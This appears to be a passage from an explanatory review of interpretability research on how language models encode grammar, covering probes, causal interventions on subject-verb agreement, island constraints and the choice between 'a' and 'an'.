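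Both studies also found some transfer between languages. In Swedish, Italian, Russian and Chinese, Wang and colleagues' probes, trained only on English, usually separated good sentences from bad ones better than probability did. In two Llama models, Li and Kim's English probes worked on other languages nearly as well as probes trained on those languages, but they worked much less well in OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B.

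Wang and colleagues then trained probes on only about ten activations chosen from all the layers. These probes still worked well, and even probes on randomly chosen activations did better than chance. Some information about grammaticality is present in so much of the network that finding it in one place is only weak evidence that the model uses it there. Neither study changed any activations, so neither shows that this direction affects whether a model produces "is" or "are".

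### Sentence trees that don't predict success

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether what a probe can read from a model is related to how well the model handles grammar. It used probes for sentence structure, drawn as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the tree links "keys" to "rust" and "cabinet" to "keys", so "cabinet" is two steps from "rust" even though the two words are adjacent.

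One of the three probes they used tries to read the number of steps between two words from their activations:

steps between word i and word j ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for the two words, B is a table of weights that the probe learns, and the double bars stand for the length of the resulting vector. If the probe works, words that are close in the tree are also close after the weights are applied, and one can rebuild the tree from the distances. The probe's score is the share of the tree's links that it recovers.

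Agarwal and colleagues trained the probes on newspaper sentences and applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, using 32 models with up to eight billion parameters. Models with high probe scores did not do better on BLiMP's minimal pairs, although they should have if a readable tree made a model better at grammar. Scores from the probe described above accounted for about 5% of the differences in overall BLiMP accuracy, which was not statistically significant, and for less than 1% of the differences in subject-verb agreement. A second version gave similar results, and scores from a probe that also predicted which word in each link depends on the other had no measurable relation to overall accuracy.

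The only significant relation was for pairs that test words like "themselves" and "herself", and only with two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues urge caution about it because a control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. They had trained this probe to read how similar two words are in meaning, so it should have had nothing to do with syntax. With many probes and many areas of grammar, a few such coincidences are likely.

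The researchers also looked at individual sentences from four difficult BLiMP sets. For agreement, they checked whether the probe recovered the link between subject and verb, and whether the model ranked the same sentence pair correctly. In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time in most models.

These findings are compatible with Li and Kim's because the probes measure different things. Li and Kim's probe detects only whether something is wrong with the sentence. A model can register that "likes" does not fit "these dogs" without having a complete tree in the form that Agarwal and colleagues looked for. The comparison across models also doesn't test whether a given model uses structure. If all 32 models contain the important links to about the same degree, differences in probe scores won't explain differences in accuracy, even if every model depends on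 those links.

That argument does not explain the mismatches on individual sentences. If a model used the link between subject and verb exactly as the probe reads it, the model should usually make an error when the probe finds no link. The model may have the information in another layer or in a form that the probe can't read, or it may rely on something else. Agarwal and colleagues did not change any activations, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. The results are strong evidence against using a tree probe's score as a measure of grammatical ability, but much weaker evidence that the models don't represent sentence structure.

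Graichen and colleagues found a similar mismatch across the literature. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported finding syntactic information, and this share did not differ much between areas of grammar, although models' accuracy on sentences did. Because probing studies report syntax about as often where models do badly as where they do well, their results are a poor measure of models' accuracy. Journals' and researchers' preference for positive results may also have raised the 85% figure.

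Only 19% of the studies in the review by Graichen and colleagues used interventions, which change something inside the model. The rest only observed models. Among 140 studies of internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, but the methods and sentences varied so much that the reviewers did not try to combine the findings into a single account of how models handle syntax.

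### Changing a verb from the inside

In a causal intervention, researchers change part of a model's internal activity and measure how its output changes. Ahuja and colleagues did this by switching off attention heads in their small transformers. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) uses interventions to trace subject-verb agreement through Gemma 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters.

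They started with pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, along the lines of "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager". The model should continue the singular one with "has" and the plural one with "have". Its preference is

preference = log P(has) − log P(have)

The researchers ran the model on both openings and saved the activations from the singular one. They then reran the plural one, replacing one component's output with its saved output from the singular one. If the preference stays the same, that component makes no difference to the verb in this sentence. If it moves towards "has", the component carries information about the subject's number. In an invented example, the preference is −3 before the replacement and +1 after it, so replacing that component's output is enough to reverse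 the choice. Repeating this for every component and word position shows where the information travels.

In the early layers, replacing the activations at the subject noun had the largest effect and made the model choose the verb form for the other number. By layer 13, one attention head had a large effect at the last word before the verb, where the model predicts the verb, so it appeared to bring the subject's number there. Other components then used this information to raise the probability of particular verb forms. The most important was a single unit, which raised the probability of "are" and "were" when its value was positive, and of "is", "has" and "was" when it was negative.

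However, another attention head in layer 17 pushed the model towards the wrong verb. The unit's negative side favoured the English singular verbs but also a few plural verbs from other languages, including Italian "sembrano" (they seem).

Next, Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined the output of the head in layer 13 for many sentences. They calculated the direction in which the output varied most, and found that sentences with singular subjects fell at one end and those with plural subjects at the other. The same head separated Spanish sentences in the same way.

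To test whether this direction affects the verb, they added or subtracted the English direction while the model processed Spanish:

new output = old output ± α × English number direction

The researchers used separate sentences to choose α, which sets the strength of the change. Adding the direction made the model prefer plural Spanish verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it made the model prefer singular verbs after plural subjects. Most other predictions stayed the same. In one example, the ten most likely next words before the change included "era", "es" and "fue", which are singular forms of "to be". After the change, the plural forms "son" and "eran" replaced them, while common words such as "de", "se" and "en" stayed on the list.

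This comes close to what tacit knowledge requires, a single internal state that produces the right output in many cases. If the model had only stored a table of English word pairs, the English direction should not change its Spanish verbs. The researchers also found a similar head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction completely reversed the preference between Spanish verb forms when the subject was plural, but only weakened it when the subject was singular.

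However, the sentences limit what the experiment can show about a rule. The verbs were forms of "to be" and "to have", the most familiar in either language, and the subject was also the first noun. The two openings in a pair have the same noun nearest the verb, so the direction can't simply record that noun's number. But it could record the number of the first noun rather than the subject, and the intervention would work equally well.

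### Islands that are only partly closed

Interventions can also show whether different constructions share a mechanism. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) studied sentences in which "what" stands for an object missing from only one half of a phrase joined by "and". The rule for across-the-board movement makes "I know what he hates art and loves" bad, and phrases like "hates art and loves" count as islands. But people usually accept "I know what she looked down and saw".

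In an earlier study, 442 people rated 46 such phrases, and the ratings ranged gradually from good to bad. Boguraev and Mahowald measured how strongly "what" led each of 25 models to predict a missing object in 33 of the phrases. These measurements correlated with people's ratings at between 0.54 and 0.80.

They then looked inside GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B. They began with ordinary sentences such as "I saw what she got", after which the sentence can end, and "I saw that she got", after which an object has to follow. A program searched for a direction along which swapping the two sentences' activations would also swap the model's predictions:

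b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here b is the list of activations that the intervention changes, s is the list from the other sentence, and a is the direction, scaled to length 1. The intervention replaces the part of b that lies along a with the corresponding part of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. If b is (2, 5), s is (7, 1) and a is (1, 0), the result is (7, 5).

The program searches for any direction that changes the model's output, so it might find one that forces the result but isn't part of the model's normal processing. As a control, Boguraev and Mahowald ran the same search with the correct continuations reversed, and measured how much better the real direction did than the control.

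The direction found in ordinary sentences also worked on phrases joined by "and", although the search had included none. It worked better on phrases where the model already expected a missing object than on those where it did not. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models handle both constructions with the same mechanism, which is partly blocked, to varying degrees, in the bad phrases.

To find what separates phrases that allow a missing object from those that don't, the researchers repeated the search with eight phrases of each kind, holding some back for testing. The resulting directions also placed phrases of intermediate acceptability roughly where the models' predictions would put them. When the researchers ran 100,000 snippets from books through GPT-2, those in which "and" joins successive actions, as in "crept up and stolen", fell near the phrases that allow a missing object,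 while those in which it joins things, as in "meat and bread", fell near the phrases that don't.

The part these sentences all share looks fairly general, but the drawbridge may be more specific to particular words. "Looked" in "looked down" has no object, while "hates" in "hates art" does, and the models may respond mainly to this difference in the first verb. A simple classifier given only the words of the first half sorted all 16 phrases correctly. Boguraev and Mahowald say they can't rule out this explanation. A model can therefore use one mechanism for several constructions and still rely on particular words to trigger it.

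### "A" or "an" before a token that does not exist

English uses "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, whatever the spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". A model trained only on text has no direct access to these sounds. It could have memorised the right article for each word, or it could have one internal feature shared by all words that begin with a vowel sound.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested this in three models with between one and three billion parameters. Each token in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, the list of numbers the model starts from when it processes that token. Kim and Lee trained a probe on about 9,000 embeddings of tokens like "apple" and "banana", whose first letter predicts the right article ("a" or "an"). They then tested it on exceptions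 like "hour" and "university", where the first letter predicts the wrong one. The probe was right on 41 of 41 exceptions in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from every embedding, a newly trained probe did no better than chance on ordinary words.

They then made 500 artificial tokens, which is a wug test without any spelling. For each token, they drew random numbers that resembled a real embedding, removed whatever lay along the probe's direction and added back an amount of their choice:

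artificial embedding = random embedding without the direction + α × direction

They asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." with the artificial token as the noun. The Chinese sentence doesn't indicate which English article to use. When α was set to the average for words like "banana", all three models strongly preferred "a". When it was set to the average for words like "apple", they preferred "an", though less strongly. The models had no training examples of the tokens from which to remember the article, and only α changed between the two conditions.

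A model has to choose the article before it writes the noun, so it needs some information about which noun is coming. Kim and Lee trained another simple probe to predict the noun from the activations when the model chooses "a" or "an". In the late layers, the right noun was among the probe's top five predictions about 90% of the time. When the researchers changed the part of these activations that corresponds to their direction, the models switched articles in up to 84% to 90% of cases. Similar experiments with artificial tokens shifted the choice between word forms in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

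Kim and Lee also gave the models the same artificial tokens and asked directly whether the noun began with a vowel sound. This time, changing α had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. A state can therefore control what a model writes without controlling its answers to questions about the same feature of language, which fits Song and colleagues' failure to find introspection about grammar.

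Kim and Lee call the direction phonological, meaning that it concerns sounds, but they labelled the training words by the articles that precede them in Wikipedia, not by recordings or phonetic spellings. The direction might therefore represent only "takes 'an'", with no further connection to vowels. Even so, one shared feature controls the article for words new to the model, which a list of memorised pairs would not do. Kim and Lee call this a rule-like generalisation in the model's behaviour and do not claim that the model applies a symbolic rule. The choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the next word, so it is much simpler than agreement across a phrase.

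### One rule or many patterns

If a model has a general rule, the same component should handle different constructions and new words. Altering that component should also change the model's output in a way that one can predict from the rule. The three sets of experiments meet these conditions to different degrees.

| | Varied constructions | New words | Effect of altering the component |
|---|---|---|---|
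| Agreement (Ferrando and Costa-jussà) | One type of sentence, in two languages | Not tested | Verb changes number; most other predictions stay the same |
| Islands (Boguraev and Mahowald) | Ordinary sentences and 33 phrases with "and" | New phrases made of real words | Expectation of a missing object changes, by different amounts |
| "A" and "an" (Kim and Lee) | One choice in English, with similar results in four other languages | 500 artificial tokens | Article changes; answers about sounds hardly do |

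Suppose a researcher alters one component of a model and measures the effect on 100 verbs in each of ten constructions. If the component carries a general agreement rule, the altered model should favour the wrong verb form in nearly all of the 1,000 combinations. If it stores only a preference between "is" and "are", only the choice between those two forms should change, in every construction. If it serves only sentences with "that" after the subject, all 100 verbs should be affected, but only in that construction. The pattern of failures would show which verbs and constructions the component affects, which a single accuracy score for the unaltered model can't show.

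The strength of the change also matters, because researchers who push activations far enough towards "are" may get a plural verb even from a model that normally uses other information. They should therefore keep the altered values within the range that ordinary sentences produce, as Kim and Lee did for much of their test with artificial tokens. They should also test whether agreement fails when the component is removed. If the verb still agrees, the model has another way to produce the right form, and the component is at most part of its knowledge of the rule.

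A first test on Gemma 2B could measure the number direction, without changing the model's activations, after "Behind the cabinets the key to the drawers". The subject, "key", is singular, but the first noun and the nearest noun are both plural. If the direction has its singular value, it follows the subject, but if it has its plural value, the component that changed verbs in English and Spanish was following a shortcut.
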